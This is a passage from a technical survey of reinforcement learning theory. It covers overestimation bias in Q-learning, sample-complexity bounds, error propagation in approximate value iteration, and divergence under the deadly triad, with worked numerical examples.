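For a path of 60 steps and five actions, e must stay below 0.00943, which is less than 1% of the goal reward. This limit depends much less on the number of actions than on the path length L. It is roughly proportional to 1/L, so a path ten times as long requires estimates about ten times as accurate.

For a given error e, Theorem 3 also limits the choice of the discount factor γ. With five actions and e = 0.1, a path of five steps requires γ between 0.52 and 0.91. At seven steps the range narrows to 0.82–0.85, and at eight or more no value of γ works. Halving e to 0.05 raises the maximum path length to 12 steps, and halving e again to 0.025 raises it to 23.

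The theorems describe averages, so "expected to fail" does not give a probability of failure. In a particular run, the excess may be smaller than average. Reversing the order of two neighbouring states' values also need not change any decision, because the agent compares actions within a state. The theorems are therefore better read as estimates of the accuracy at which problems begin than as exact limits.

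They also depend on discounting. Thrun and Schwartz point out that if each step instead carried a fixed penalty, neighbouring values would differ by the same amount at any distance from the goal. An excess smaller than that penalty would then not change the order of the values, however long the path. The total overestimate would still grow, now in proportion to the number of steps and without limit.

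### Uniform and uneven inflation

An accumulated bias of 6.6 need not do any damage. In a task that never ends, suppose the largest estimate in every state is too high by the same c. If every stored value equals Q* + B, the average target is

r + γ(max Q* + B + c) = Q* + γ(B + c) = Q* + B

so the inflated values reproduce themselves. Every action's value is too high by B, and the greedy policy is still optimal. In the goal problem the same c causes trouble because the value at the goal is fixed at 1, so the excess, B(1−γ^m), depends on the distance.

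Differences in the number of actions have a similar effect. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 has to choose between two endless routes. The first gives a reward of 0.5 per step and has one action in each state. The second gives 0.45 per step and has five equivalent actions in each state, with errors of up to 0.1 in their estimated values. The true values of the routes are 5 and 4.5. The first route's learned value averages 5 because there is only one action to take the maximum over. The second route's average rises by 0.6 to 5.1, so the agent tends to prefer it.

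Lee, Hu and He (2021), in *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning*, expect the bias to cause particular problems when the number of actions varies between states and the agent explores according to its current estimates. The agent then tends to try the actions with the largest biases, which worsens its exploration and slows its learning.

### Errors that never average out

The bias accumulates through this recursion only if learning does not remove the errors in the estimates. In Thrun and Schwartz's model, the errors persist because they come from the function approximator, whose noise does not shrink with further training. Whether the noise changes between updates matters little. If each estimate in each state had a fixed random error, the largest estimate in a state would still exceed the true value by c on average, and the same excess would enter at every step.

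Thrun and Schwartz expected overestimation to fade for methods that store every training example, since their errors may approach zero as the examples accumulate. A network of fixed size, however, is likely to keep some minimum error. Thrun and Schwartz also list uniform and independent errors, deterministic transitions and no costs as limiting assumptions. They suspect, but do not prove, that the effects carry over when these assumptions do not hold.

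In a lookup table, the errors can average out. Q-learning is then guaranteed to converge to Q* only if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Lee and colleagues state this condition as requiring the sum of the step sizes to be infinite and the sum of their squares to be finite. The infinite sum lets an estimate move as far as necessary from its starting value, while the finite sum of squares makes the random part of the updates die out.

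The maximum does not prevent convergence. If every estimate is within some distance D of its true value, the largest estimate in a state is within D of the largest true value, because taking a maximum cannot enlarge the greatest error. The average target is therefore within γD of Q*. With shrinking step sizes the noise averages out, and all the estimates eventually lie within a distance only slightly larger than γD. Repeating the argument brings the distance down to zero. The maximisation bias, which the recursion treated as a constant c, is part of the error in the target, so it also falls to zero.

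Convergence can still be extremely slow. One example is a state whose only action returns to it, with a step size of 1/t for update t, as in an ordinary average. Each update reduces the average error by a fraction (1−γ)/t, so after t updates the error is proportional to t^−(1−γ). Halving the error requires multiplying the number of updates by 2^(1/(1−γ)), which is 1,024 for γ = 0.9 and about 10³⁰ for γ = 0.99. The same exponential factor appears in a bound that Eyal Even-Dar and Yishay Mansour proved in 2003 for Q-learning with this step size. Larger steps, such as 1/(1+(1−γ)t), avoid this factor. With the 1/t step size, errors of either sign decay slowly, so an overestimate from early in training can outlast any practical experiment, as in van Hasselt's roulette problem, described in a later section.

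### What a constant step leaves behind

In practice, many people use a constant step size, which gives recent samples a fixed weight, so the noise in the estimates never disappears. A small example shows the effect on the maximum. One state has two actions, both of which return to it, with normally distributed rewards of mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Both true values are therefore 0. The learner updates both estimates at every step with step size α.

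The two targets contain the same bootstrapped term, which cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other. The difference between the estimates is therefore a running average of reward noise. It has mean 0 and, in the long run, variance 2ασ²/(2−α). The larger estimate exceeds the average of the two by half the size of this difference, which on average is

c = σ√(α/(π(2−α)))

The average estimate x settles at γc/(1−γ), the solution of x = γ(x + c). This is the same as Thrun and Schwartz's limit B, but here it arises in a lookup table, with no approximation error. For σ = 1, the long-run overestimates are as follows.

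| Step size α | Excess per update c | Overestimate, γ = 0.9 | Overestimate, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.129 | 1.16 | 12.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.040 | 0.36 | 4.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.11 | 1.2 |

For small α the overestimate is proportional to √α, so reducing it tenfold requires a step size a hundred times smaller, which makes learning about a hundred times slower. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (2025) proves a general bound that agrees with this scaling. With a constant step size, the mean squared error shrinks geometrically to a level of order α, so the typical error is of order √α.

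The example has two equally good actions, whereas Zhang and Xie (2024), in *Constant Stepsize Q-learning*, analyse the case in which every state has a single best action. They prove that the estimates keep fluctuating around an average that differs from Q* by an amount proportional to α, plus smaller terms. Averaging the estimates over time removes the fluctuations but not this bias. Subtracting the average obtained with step size 2α from twice the average obtained with α cancels the part of the bias proportional to α.

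The bias Zhang and Xie analyse is different from maximisation bias. When one action is clearly best and the fluctuations are small, the maximum nearly always selects that action, and the update behaves as if the learner were evaluating a fixed policy. Zhang and Xie's proof treats this linear part separately and shows that the effect of the maximum is of higher order in α. Even without a maximum, correlations between successive samples can produce a bias proportional to α. Maximisation bias in tabular Q-learning with a constant step size is therefore mainly a problem when actions are tied or nearly tied.

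### The average error after many updates

Jensen's inequality shows that the maximum of unbiased estimates is, on average, at least as large as the true maximum. Lee and colleagues prove a similar result for repeated updates. They assume a lookup table, a constant step size, independent samples and a starting table whose errors average zero. Under these assumptions, the average error of every estimate is at least zero after any number of updates.

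The proof compares Q-learning with an imaginary learner that starts from the same table and receives the same noise. The imaginary learner's target uses the next state's estimate for the truly optimal action, whereas Q-learning's target uses the largest estimate. The largest estimate is never smaller than the estimate for the optimal action, and higher estimates lead to higher targets, so Q-learning's values never fall below the imaginary learner's. The imaginary learner's update contains no maximum and is linear, so if its errors average zero at the start, they continue to average zero. Q-learning's average error therefore cannot be negative, and it is positive wherever its estimates are sometimes higher than the imaginary learner's.

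The weak point is the assumption that errors in the starting table average zero, which a programmer could guarantee only by knowing Q* at least on average. Most tables start at zero, so if the rewards are positive, the first estimates are too low. The maximum still raises the estimates relative to the imaginary learner's, but they need not exceed Q*.

### How many samples Q-learning needs

Convergence theorems of this kind describe what happens with unlimited data. Finite-sample theory is about how many samples a method needs before every estimate is within ε of Q* with high probability. In *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2021) work out this number for Q-learning with a lookup table and a simulator. In each round, the simulator draws one next state for every state-action pair, and the learner updates all its estimates. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

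Let S be the number of states and A the number of actions. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the required number of samples is

- S/((1−γ)³ε²) with one action
- SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) with two or more actions

With only one action there is nothing to maximise over, so Q-learning is the same as TD evaluation of a fixed policy. With one action or several, no method can do better than a sample requirement that grows with the third power of the effective horizon. The best earlier bounds for Q-learning grew with the fifth power, and it was unclear how much of the gap was due to the algorithm and how much to loose analysis. Martin Wainwright observed a fourth power in numerical experiments in 2019 but did not prove it.

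For γ = 0.99, the extra factor 1/(1−γ) is 100. The fourth power also holds when the data come from a single long run of the agent. In that case, the inverse of the frequency with which the agent visits its rarest state–action pair replaces the number of pairs SA, and an added term accounts for how long the starting point influences the run.

### The four-state example

Li and colleagues built a four-state problem to prove that the fourth power is unavoidable for ordinary Q-learning. The probability of staying is p = (4γ−1)/(3γ), or about 0.997 for γ = 0.99.

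| State | Actions | Reward per step | Next state | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2, identical | 1 | 1 with probability p, otherwise 0 | 3/(4(1−γ)) |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 with probability p, otherwise 0 | 3/(4(1−γ)) |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1/(1−γ) |

All estimates start at zero, and the learner makes T rounds of updates. The proof shows that a large error remains in at least one state, whether the step size is constant or has the form 1/(1+b(1−γ)t) for any positive b.

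If the constant step size α is below about 1/((1−γ)T), the estimate for state 2 does not have time to rise from zero to its true value. If α is above about 1/((1−γ)²T), the estimate fluctuates too much. For step sizes between these limits, the proof uses state 1, where the two actions are identical but receive separate samples. Their estimates therefore differ by chance, and the larger one is too high on average.

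A rough calculation explains the fourth power. The value of the next state is zero with a probability proportional to 1−γ and about 1/(1−γ) otherwise, so a single sample has a variance proportional to 1/(1−γ). Averaging with step size α reduces the variance to about α/(1−γ). The average excess c of the larger estimate is proportional to the standard deviation, √(α/(1−γ)), which equals 1/((1−γ)√T) at the lower end of the middle range, α = 1/((1−γ)T). Bootstrapping then multiplies the excess by 1/(1−γp) = 3/(4(1−γ)), just as in the recursion along a path. The accumulated bias is therefore about 1/((1−γ)²√T), and reducing it to ε takes about 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²) rounds.

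With a single action, the samples are just as noisy, but the errors are both positive and negative, so they partly cancel as they accumulate. Repeated updates multiply their typical size by only about √(1/(1−γ)), while a bias with a constant sign grows by the full 1/(1−γ), which is larger by a factor of √(1/(1−γ)). Because the number of samples needed scales with the square of the error, the bias adds one factor of 1/(1−γ), which is the gap between the third and fourth powers.

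State 3 is needed because the estimates start too low, and what remains of this initial error could happen to cancel the overestimate in state 1. State 3 has no randomness, so its estimate is too low by exactly what remains of its own initial error. If that remainder is large enough to hide the overestimate in state 1, the estimate for state 3 is wrong instead.

The example ties the extra samples to overestimation more directly than a comparison of upper bounds could, because the proof analyzes the bias itself. However, it concerns the accuracy of the values, not the quality of the policy. The only choice is between two identical actions, so every policy is optimal from the start. The theorem therefore does not show that the number of samples Q-learning needs to find good actions grows with the fourth power.

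Removing the overestimation would not necessarily close the gap. Li and colleagues note that it is unclear whether Double Q-learning provably needs fewer samples than ordinary Q-learning. Variance-reduced Q-learning, which keeps the maximum but reduces the noise in the updates, reaches the third power. Model-based methods, which first estimate the transition probabilities and then solve the resulting problem, also reach it but use more memory. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) still lists as an open question whether a method without such a model can be optimal for all amounts of data and keep its memory advantage.

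### Positive and negative errors

Lee instead tracks positive and negative errors separately. The largest estimate in the next state can be too low only if the estimates for all the optimal actions are too low, and then by no more than the smallest of those errors. But any action can make it too high, including a poor one whose estimate happens to be the largest. With a lookup table and a constant step size, the bound on negative errors therefore shrinks at the rate of a learner that evaluates one fixed optimal policy. The bound on positive errors has to allow for every possible sequence of greedy policies, so it shrinks at the same rate or more slowly.

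The bound on positive errors also allows more noise to remain in the long run. If the learner updates all state–action pairs equally often and γ = 0.9, the permanent part of the bound is 19 times as large for positive errors as for negative ones.

Lee calls this indirect evidence of overestimation. Each bound limits how large an error can be, and the actual error may be much smaller. The bound on positive errors may shrink more slowly because those errors last longer, or only because the proof has to cover sequences of policies that never occur. The result also does not imply that the average error is positive. To show that the difference can be real, Lee constructs an example where the errors themselves can be calculated.

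The example has one state and two actions that both return to it with reward 0, so both true values are 0. The discount factor is 0.9 and the step size is 0.05. Action 1 receives 90% of the updates and action 2 receives 10%. The estimates start at −20 for action 1 and +1 for action 2. If we replace each update with its average, the negative error halves after 14 updates and disappears after about 69, while the positive error takes 1,386 updates to halve.

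Some of this contrast comes from the unequal updates, because the learner rarely updates the action with the positive error. Swapping the two starting values separates the effect of the unequal updates from the effect of the errors themselves.

| Action | Share of updates | Updates to halve an error of +1 | Updates to halve an error of −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 154 | 14 |
| 2 | 10% | 1,386 | 132 |

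For either action, the positive error lasts about ten times as long as the negative one, a ratio that matches the effective horizon of ten. The action with the highest estimate bootstraps from its own value, so each update removes only a fraction α(1−γ) of its error. The other action bootstraps from an estimate that is already close to the truth, so each update removes nearly a fraction α. This averaged version has no noise, and the positive error comes entirely from the starting table, so the example shows that the maximum can preserve an overestimate. The two-action problem with random rewards shows that the maximum can also create one.

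## Theory: how approximation errors spread in off-policy learning

In a lookup table, an inflated target changes one estimate, and the excess reaches other states only when later updates bootstrap from that estimate. A neural network computes all its estimates from shared parameters, so the same update also changes the estimates for other states and actions. Some errors may then never average out, and an excess can reach states the agent has not visited. If the data come from a policy other than the one the agent is learning about, errors can grow without limit, even if the target contains no maximum.

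### Worst-case error bounds

Approximate value iteration is a simple model of Q-learning with function approximation. In each round, the learner computes targets for all state–action pairs from its current estimates and then fits a function to those targets. TQ denotes the expected targets computed from estimates Q, given by the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation with Q in place of Q*.

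The fit is imperfect, so the next estimates are Q_(k+1) = TQ_k + ε_k, where ε_k is the fitting error in round k and varies between state-action pairs. Suppose that every fitting error lies between −e and e.

Let D_k be the largest error of the estimates Q_k relative to Q*. As in the convergence argument for lookup tables, the average targets are within γD_k of Q*, and fitting adds at most e:

D_(k+1) ≤ γD_k + e

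Suppose each round of fitting adds an error of at most e, and the discount factor γ is less than 1. Over many rounds, the starting error shrinks toward zero and the fitting errors add up to at most e(1 + γ + γ² + …), so in the long run no estimate is off by more than e/(1−γ).

The loss from acting on these estimates can be larger. If every estimate is within D of Q*, the greedy policy can prefer an action that is worse by up to 2D, because the estimate for the best action may be D too low and the estimate for the other D too high. The policy can make such a mistake at every later step, which costs at most 2D(γ + γ² + …) = 2γD/(1−γ). Substituting D = e/(1−γ) gives

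Q* − greedy policy's value ≤ 2γe/(1−γ)²

Munos (2007), in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*, proves this bound for both state values and action values.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the fitting error is at most e = 0.01, or 1% of the largest reward. The largest possible loss is γ/(1−γ), because Q* and the greedy policy's value differ only after the first action.

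| γ | Bound on the value error | Bound on the policy's loss | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 198 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 19,980 | 999 |

With γ = 0.99, the bound on the loss is 198, but even the worst policy in this problem loses at most 99, so the bound doesn't exclude any policy. This happens whenever e is at least (1−γ)/2, which is 0.05 for γ = 0.9 but only 0.005 for γ = 0.99.

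If the estimates stop changing, a much tighter bound applies. Settled estimates satisfy Q = TQ + ε. The greedy policy takes the actions that the maximum in T selects, so the same equation holds if we replace the maximum with the greedy policy's choice. The estimates are therefore within e/(1−γ) of both Q* and the greedy policy's own value, so the policy loses at most 2e/(1−γ). For γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, this bound is 2 instead of 198. However, Munos points out that approximate value iteration is not guaranteed to converge.

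### Average errors and concentrability

The worst-case fitting error is hard to control because regression methods usually minimise an average error over the training data, which can be small even when the error in a rare state is large. For example, if a state supplies one sample in 1,000 and the fit is perfect everywhere else, an absolute error of 10 in that state produces an average absolute error of only 0.01. A policy that spent all its time in that state would encounter 1,000 times the average error.

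Munos's main result replaces the worst-case error with the average error, multiplied by a factor for this mismatch. Let μ be the distribution of states in the data and ν the distribution of starting states over which we measure performance. For each number of steps m, define c(m) as the largest value of

(probability of being in state y after m steps) / μ(y)

over all states y and all sequences of m policies, starting from ν. The concentrability coefficient is a weighted average of these ratios:

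C = (1−γ)² Σ_m m γ^(m−1) c(m)

Munos calls it a concentration coefficient. If the average absolute fitting error is at most ε in every round, the greedy policy's average loss is in the long run at most

2γCε/(1−γ)²

For the root-mean-square error, √C takes the place of C.

With N states and uniform distributions μ and ν, C lies between 1 and N. It is 1 if every action leads to a uniformly random state or if every policy permutes the states, because then no policy can concentrate its visits on particular states. It is N if some policy sends the agent from every state to the same one. In that case the average-error bound is no better than the worst-case bound.

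Munos illustrates the difference with a chain of N states. The agent moves left or right, each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and the two end states trap the agent and give a reward of 1 per step. The approximate value function must be a straight line along the chain. In the first round, the targets are 1 at both ends and 0 elsewhere. The line that minimizes the maximum error is a constant 0.5, with an error of 0.5 for any N. The line that minimizes the average absolute error is a constant 0, with an average error of 2/N. After m steps of always moving left, the probability of being in the leftmost state is at most 1 + 0.9m times its probability under μ. For γ = 0.9, this gives a C of at most 18.1 for any N. With 100,000 states, the average-error bound is therefore about 0.07, while the worst-case bound is 90, even though no value in the problem exceeds 10.

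Off-policy data can make C very large. If some policy can reach a state that never occurs in the data, C is infinite and the bound is useless. C is this large partly because it allows for every sequence of policies, including ones the learner would never follow. Farahmand, Szepesvári and Munos (2010) tightened the result by showing that the loss depends on an average of the squared ratio between two distributions instead of its largest value. They also found that errors in later rounds matter more, because each further round multiplies the effect of an old error by γ.

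### The sign of the errors

These bounds depend only on the size of the fitting errors. A fit that is too high by e everywhere has the same bound as one that is too low by e everywhere, though the first leads to overestimation and the second to underestimation. In both cases the values are off by the full e/(1−γ), and the greedy policy is still optimal.

Munos's proof does contain the sign before it takes absolute values. Let V_n(s) be the estimated value of state s after n rounds, V*(s) its optimal value, and u_k the amount by which the fit in round k overshoots its target, which is negative if the fit is too low. Apart from a starting error that dies out,

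Σ_k γ^(n−1−k) E_opt[u_k] ≤ V_n − V* ≤ Σ_k γ^(n−1−k) E_greedy[u_k]

Both sums run over rounds k from 0 to n−1. E_opt averages the overshoot over the states an agent would reach after n−1−k steps of the optimal policy. E_greedy does the same for an agent that follows the learner's successive greedy policies.

Suppose the overshoots average zero in every state over repeated runs. The optimal policy does not depend on the errors, so the lower limit also averages zero, and the average value error cannot be negative. The greedy policies do depend on the errors, because an overshoot in a state makes them more likely to visit that state. The upper limit can therefore have a positive average. The same asymmetry appeared in the comparison of Q-learning with an imaginary learner that always uses the truly optimal action.

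In the example of Thrun and Schwartz's model with five actions, errors of up to 0.1 and γ = 0.9, taking the maximum turns errors that average zero into an accumulated bias of 0.6. This is 60% of the worst-case limit of 0.1/(1−0.9) = 1, the largest error that any pattern of fitting errors of up to 0.1 could cause.

When the function cannot match the targets, the fitting errors need not average to zero. The lecture notes *Approximate Dynamic Programming* describe one of Boyan and Moore's examples, in which an agent crosses a square to reach a goal in one corner. The values are costs, so the learner takes a minimum, and the harmful errors are underestimates. A quadratic function could represent the true costs exactly, because they are linear, but it cannot match the intermediate targets, which are flat in the middle of the square and bend down to zero at the goal. Its best fit to those targets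 is too low in the corner opposite the goal. In the next round, the estimated cost of moving away from the goal is therefore too low, which lowers the targets and makes the next fit worse. After 127 rounds the estimated costs were hundreds below zero, although no true cost is negative. There was no random noise, but taking the minimum still favoured errors that made states look better than they were.

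### How one biased target changes other estimates

Duan, Guan and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic*, calculate what a single inflated target does to a network. Let δ be the average excess of the largest estimate in the next state, and β the step size of the network's parameters. A Q-learning step changes the parameters by

β (target − Q(s,a)) ∇Q(s,a)

where the gradient ∇Q(s,a) lists how much Q(s,a) changes per unit change in each parameter. The excess raises the target by γδ on average, so it adds βγδ∇Q(s,a) to the parameters. For a small step, the resulting bias in the updated estimate is about

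βγδ ‖∇Q(s,a)‖²

This is the extra parameter change multiplied by the estimate's sensitivity to the parameters. In a lookup table, the squared length of the gradient is 1, so the expression reduces to the step size times γδ.

The formula covers only the pair that the learner updates, but the same expansion gives the bias at any other pair (ŝ,â):

βγδ ∇Q(ŝ,â)·∇Q(s,a)

The dot product measures how similarly the two estimates respond to the parameters. It is zero for different entries of a lookup table, but usually not for a network. For example, if a function has two parameters and the updated pair has gradient (1, 2), then with β = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.067, the updated estimate rises by 0.030. An estimate with gradient (1, 1) rises by 0.018, one with gradient (2, −1) stays the same, and one with gradient (−1, 0) falls by 0.006. A positive bias in one target therefore raises the estimates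 that respond similarly, but it can lower others.

Duan and colleagues assume that the errors have mean zero and do not depend on the state, the action or the parameters. A network computes its estimates from the parameters, so its errors are unlikely to be fully independent of them. The expression also describes only one small step.

Whether errors grow over many steps depends largely on how each update changes its own next target. Let x be the updated state-action pair and x′ the pair that supplies the value in the target. An update moves the estimate at x in proportion to ∇Q(x)·∇Q(x) and the target in proportion to γ∇Q(x′)·∇Q(x). When the target moves further than the estimate, the update widens the gap it should have closed. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) extends this comparison to all pairs in a dataset. It subtracts the matrix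 of dot products between the data pairs from γ times the matrix of dot products between their successors and the data pairs. If the largest eigenvalue of the result is positive, learning may diverge because some combination of errors reinforces itself.

### Divergence without a maximum

This feedback does not require a choice between actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) explains it with an example by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy that has two states and one parameter, w. The estimated value of the first state is w and that of the second is 2w. The first state leads to the second, which returns to itself. All rewards are zero, so both true values are zero and w = 0 is exactly right.

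Suppose the learner updates only the first state. Its target is γ·2w and its estimate is w, so each update with step size α changes w by

α(2γw − w) = α(2γ−1)w

If γ is greater than 1/2, this moves any nonzero w further from zero. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, each update multiplies w by 1.098. Starting from w = 1, the estimate for the first state is about 11,500 after 100 updates and keeps growing.

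If w starts at −1, the estimate reaches −11,500 instead, so the loop amplifies underestimates as much as overestimates. The loop arises because raising the first state's estimate by one unit raises the second state's by two, and it occurs even without random errors.

Updates of the second state counteract the growth. Its target is 2γw and its estimate is 2w, and w has twice the effect on it, so an update changes w by −4α(1−γ)w. For small steps, w shrinks only if the learner updates the second state more than

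(2γ−1)/(4(1−γ))

times for each update of the first. This ratio is 2 for γ = 0.9 and 24.5 for γ = 0.99. An agent that learns from its own path through the problem satisfies the condition easily, because it visits the first state once and then stays in the second. If the learner updates both states equally often, w diverges for γ above 5/6. In a two-state example in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), one state supplies 99% of the data, and the average update pushes the parameter away from zero at a rate of 0.97 times its current value.

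Fitting the targets more exactly does not solve the problem. With γ = 0.9 and w = 1, both targets are 1.8. The values w and 2w cannot both equal 1.8, so least squares sets the new w to 1.08. (*Approximate Dynamic Programming* gives 1.2 for this step, which appears to be an arithmetic error.) Each further round multiplies w by 1.08. The limit e/(1−γ) does not apply here because it assumes a fixed bound on the fitting error. The first fit misses the targets by 0.72 and 0.36, and these errors grow in proportion to w.

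In this example, a target network slows the divergence but does not prevent it, because w still grows each time the learner copies it. Adding a second parameter u, so that the values are w(1+u) and w(2+u), makes learning converge in a simulation by van Hasselt and colleagues. The values rise steeply and then return to zero. A more flexible function can therefore recover from growth that looks like divergence.

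### Baird's counterexample and the deadly triad

In the two-state example, one parameter has to represent two values. Leemon Baird's 1995 counterexample shows that learning can diverge even when the function can represent every possible set of values. It has seven states and no rewards. One action, drawn as a solid line, always leads to state 7, and the other, drawn as a dashed line, leads to one of states 1 to 6 at random.

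In a common version, the learner evaluates the policy that always takes the solid action. The estimates are 2θ_i + θ_0 for states 1 to 6 and θ_7 + 2θ_0 for state 7, so all seven depend on θ_0. Suppose the target for each of the first six states exceeds its estimate by d, and the learner updates each of these states once with a small step size α. Each θ_i then rises by 2αd and θ_0 rises by 6αd. The six estimates rise by 10αd, but the estimate for state 7, from which they bootstrap, rises by 12αd. With γ = 0.99 the targets rise by 11.9αd, so the gap widens. Updating state 7 corrects little, because with γ close to 1 its target is almost equal to its estimate.

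*Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (2022) gives a Q-learning version with 14 state–action pairs and 14 linearly independent features. These features can represent any table of action values, but Q-learning still diverges when the agent picks the two actions equally often.

These examples combine function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, which Sutton and Barto call the deadly triad. In the two-state problem, removing any one of the three makes the value estimates converge to zero. If each state had its own parameter, updating the first state would not change its target. If the targets were observed total rewards, they would always be zero. If the data were on-policy, the learner would update the second state often enough to correct its estimate.

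Q-learning with a network combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, which together are called the deadly triad. As van Hasselt and colleagues note, a replay buffer makes the data even more off-policy because it contains transitions from many old policies. The triad makes divergence possible, but whether it happens depends on how the parameters link the estimates, how far the data differ from what the policy being learned would produce, and the discount factor.

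### How maximisation bias and feedback reinforce each other

Maximisation bias requires at least two actions with different errors, and it is positive on average. In Thrun and Schwartz's model, it accumulates to no more than γc/(1−γ), where c is the average amount by which the largest estimate is too high. The feedback loop in the two-state problem requires shared parameters, but it can occur with a single action and no noise. It can push estimates up or down without limit, so a very large estimate alone is not evidence of maximisation bias.

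The bias can nevertheless start the loop. At w = 0 the two-state problem is in equilibrium, and without errors w would stay there. Now suppose the second state has several equally good actions with noisy estimates, so that the largest is 2w + c on average. The average update of the first state becomes

α[(2γ−1)w + γc]

With c = 0.067, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, w rises from 0 to about 770 in 100 updates. Almost all of the final error comes from the feedback. The maximum only starts the growth and adds a small amount at each step.

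Even when learning converges, sharing parameters can enlarge the bias. For γ = 0.4, the same update converges to γc/(1−2γ) = 0.133. If the second state had its own parameter, fixed at the correct value, the first state's estimate would be too high by only γc = 0.027.

The maximum can also determine the direction of the feedback. Suppose the second state has two actions with estimates 2w and −2w, and the learner again updates only the first state. The larger estimate is 2|w|, so an update changes w by α(2γ|w| − w). If w is positive, it grows as before. If w is negative, each update moves it toward zero. So w can now diverge only upward, whereas without the maximum it could diverge in either direction.

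Growing parameters may in turn increase the maximisation bias. If the estimates for different actions depend on the same parameters in different ways, multiplying those parameters by ten also multiplies the differences between the estimates' errors, and the average excess c, by ten. In the Atari experiments by van Hasselt and colleagues (described in the section on deep networks), unrealistically large values were less common with targets that reduce maximisation bias.

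### Choices that the function cannot combine

Function approximation also limits which greedy policies an agent can follow. The maximum in the target can select an action in the next state even when no parameter setting makes both that action and the current one greedy in their respective states. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (2018), call the resulting error delusional bias. They stress that it has a different source from the overestimation caused by taking a maximum over noisy estimates.

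Their main example is a chain of four states without discounting. Moving forward in all four states earns 2. In the first state, the agent can instead take an immediate reward of 0.3 and then jump to the last state with probability 0.1. The estimated value of stopping in state 2 or 3 is fixed at 0. The estimated value of moving forward is 0.8θ in state 2 and −θ in state 3, so no θ makes moving forward the greedy choice in both.

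The best policy the function can represent takes the 0.3, moves forward if it reaches the last state, and earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 on average. When the agent acts at random half the time, Q-learning converges to a policy that earns only 0.3. A high estimate for moving forward in state 3 raises the target for moving forward in state 2. Fitting that target pushes θ up, which lowers the estimates for moving forward in states 3 and 4, since both equal −θ. The updates settle at a compromise where the estimate for moving forward in state 4 is about 0.24 instead of its true value of 2, so the agent stops there.

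Delusional bias can cause underestimation as well as overestimation, and Lu and colleagues also construct a case where it makes learning diverge. More data does not remove the bias. In their example, Q-learning finds the best representable policy if it skips the updates that assume an impossible combination of choices.

Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation*, show that a related problem remains without bootstrapping, noise or off-policy data. In their example, going left from state A leads through B and D and earns 0 in total, while going right leads through C and E and earns 2. The true values are 0 for B, −1 for D, 2 for C and 3 for E. The approximate value function must assign the same value to B and E, and the same value to C and D. The learner evaluates its current policy perfectly on the states that the policy visits, and then chooses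 greedily in A.

| Current policy | Estimate for B and E | Estimate for C and D | Greedy choice in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | −1 | left |
| Right | 3 | 2 | left |

When the agent goes right, the value 3 for E carries over to B, which the agent does not visit. B then appears better than C, so the agent switches to left. Its new data correct the estimate for B but also give C the value of D, so the agent continues to go left. It always ends with the worse policy, even though the function can represent the better one and evaluate it without error. This happens because, as in the concentrability bounds, the greedy choice depends on states that the data do not cover.

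### When learning with shared parameters is stable

Several methods avoid divergence by changing the update. Baird proposed directly minimising the difference between estimates and targets by adjusting both, but this is slow and needs two independent samples of the next state for each update. Gradient TD methods add a correction to the ordinary update. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves convergence for one of them, TDC, with off-policy data and eligibility traces, which let one update affect estimates for earlier states. *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) keeps the ordinary update but restricts the problem to chains in which moves between any two states are equally frequent in both directions in the long run. The two-state example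 is not reversible, because the second state never leads back to the first.

Convergence does not guarantee accurate values. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) uses an example by Zico Kolter with two states, each of which leads to either state with equal probability. The true values are 1 and 1.05, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The approximator can represent only values of the form w and 1.06w, so w = 1 is off by just 0.01 in the second state. With equal updates of both states, ordinary TD learning converges to w = 0.98. If the first state receives 68% of the updates, w converges to about 7, and at 68.4% it converges to about 71. Changing only the data distribution can therefore cause large overestimates, even though the updates involve no maximum and do not diverge.

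For neural networks, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, derive a condition under which the average update always moves the parameters closer to a solution. The condition has an off-policy part and a nonlinear part. For the off-policy part, consider a small change in the parameters, and let b be its effect on the current estimate and a its effect on the next state's estimate. The average of

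γab − b²

must be negative for every such change. In the two-state example, b = 1 and a = 2, which gives 2γ − 1, the growth rate found above. With on-policy data, a² and b² have the same average, so γab cannot outweigh b². With off-policy data, a can be much larger than b. The nonlinear part depends on the curvature of the network's output and is zero for linear functions.

Layer normalisation limits a. It subtracts the mean of a layer's outputs and divides by their standard deviation. Gallici and colleagues' version also divides by the square root of the layer's width, so the resulting vector's length is at most 1, whatever the input or the earlier weights. The expression γab − b² is at most γ²a²/4, which is about 0.245 when a = 1 and γ = 0.99. This bound limits instability but does not guarantee stability. Slightly stronger ℓ² regularisation, which pulls the final layer's weights towards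 zero, makes the off-policy part negative. As the network becomes wider, the nonlinear part and the effect of the earlier layers shrink towards zero.

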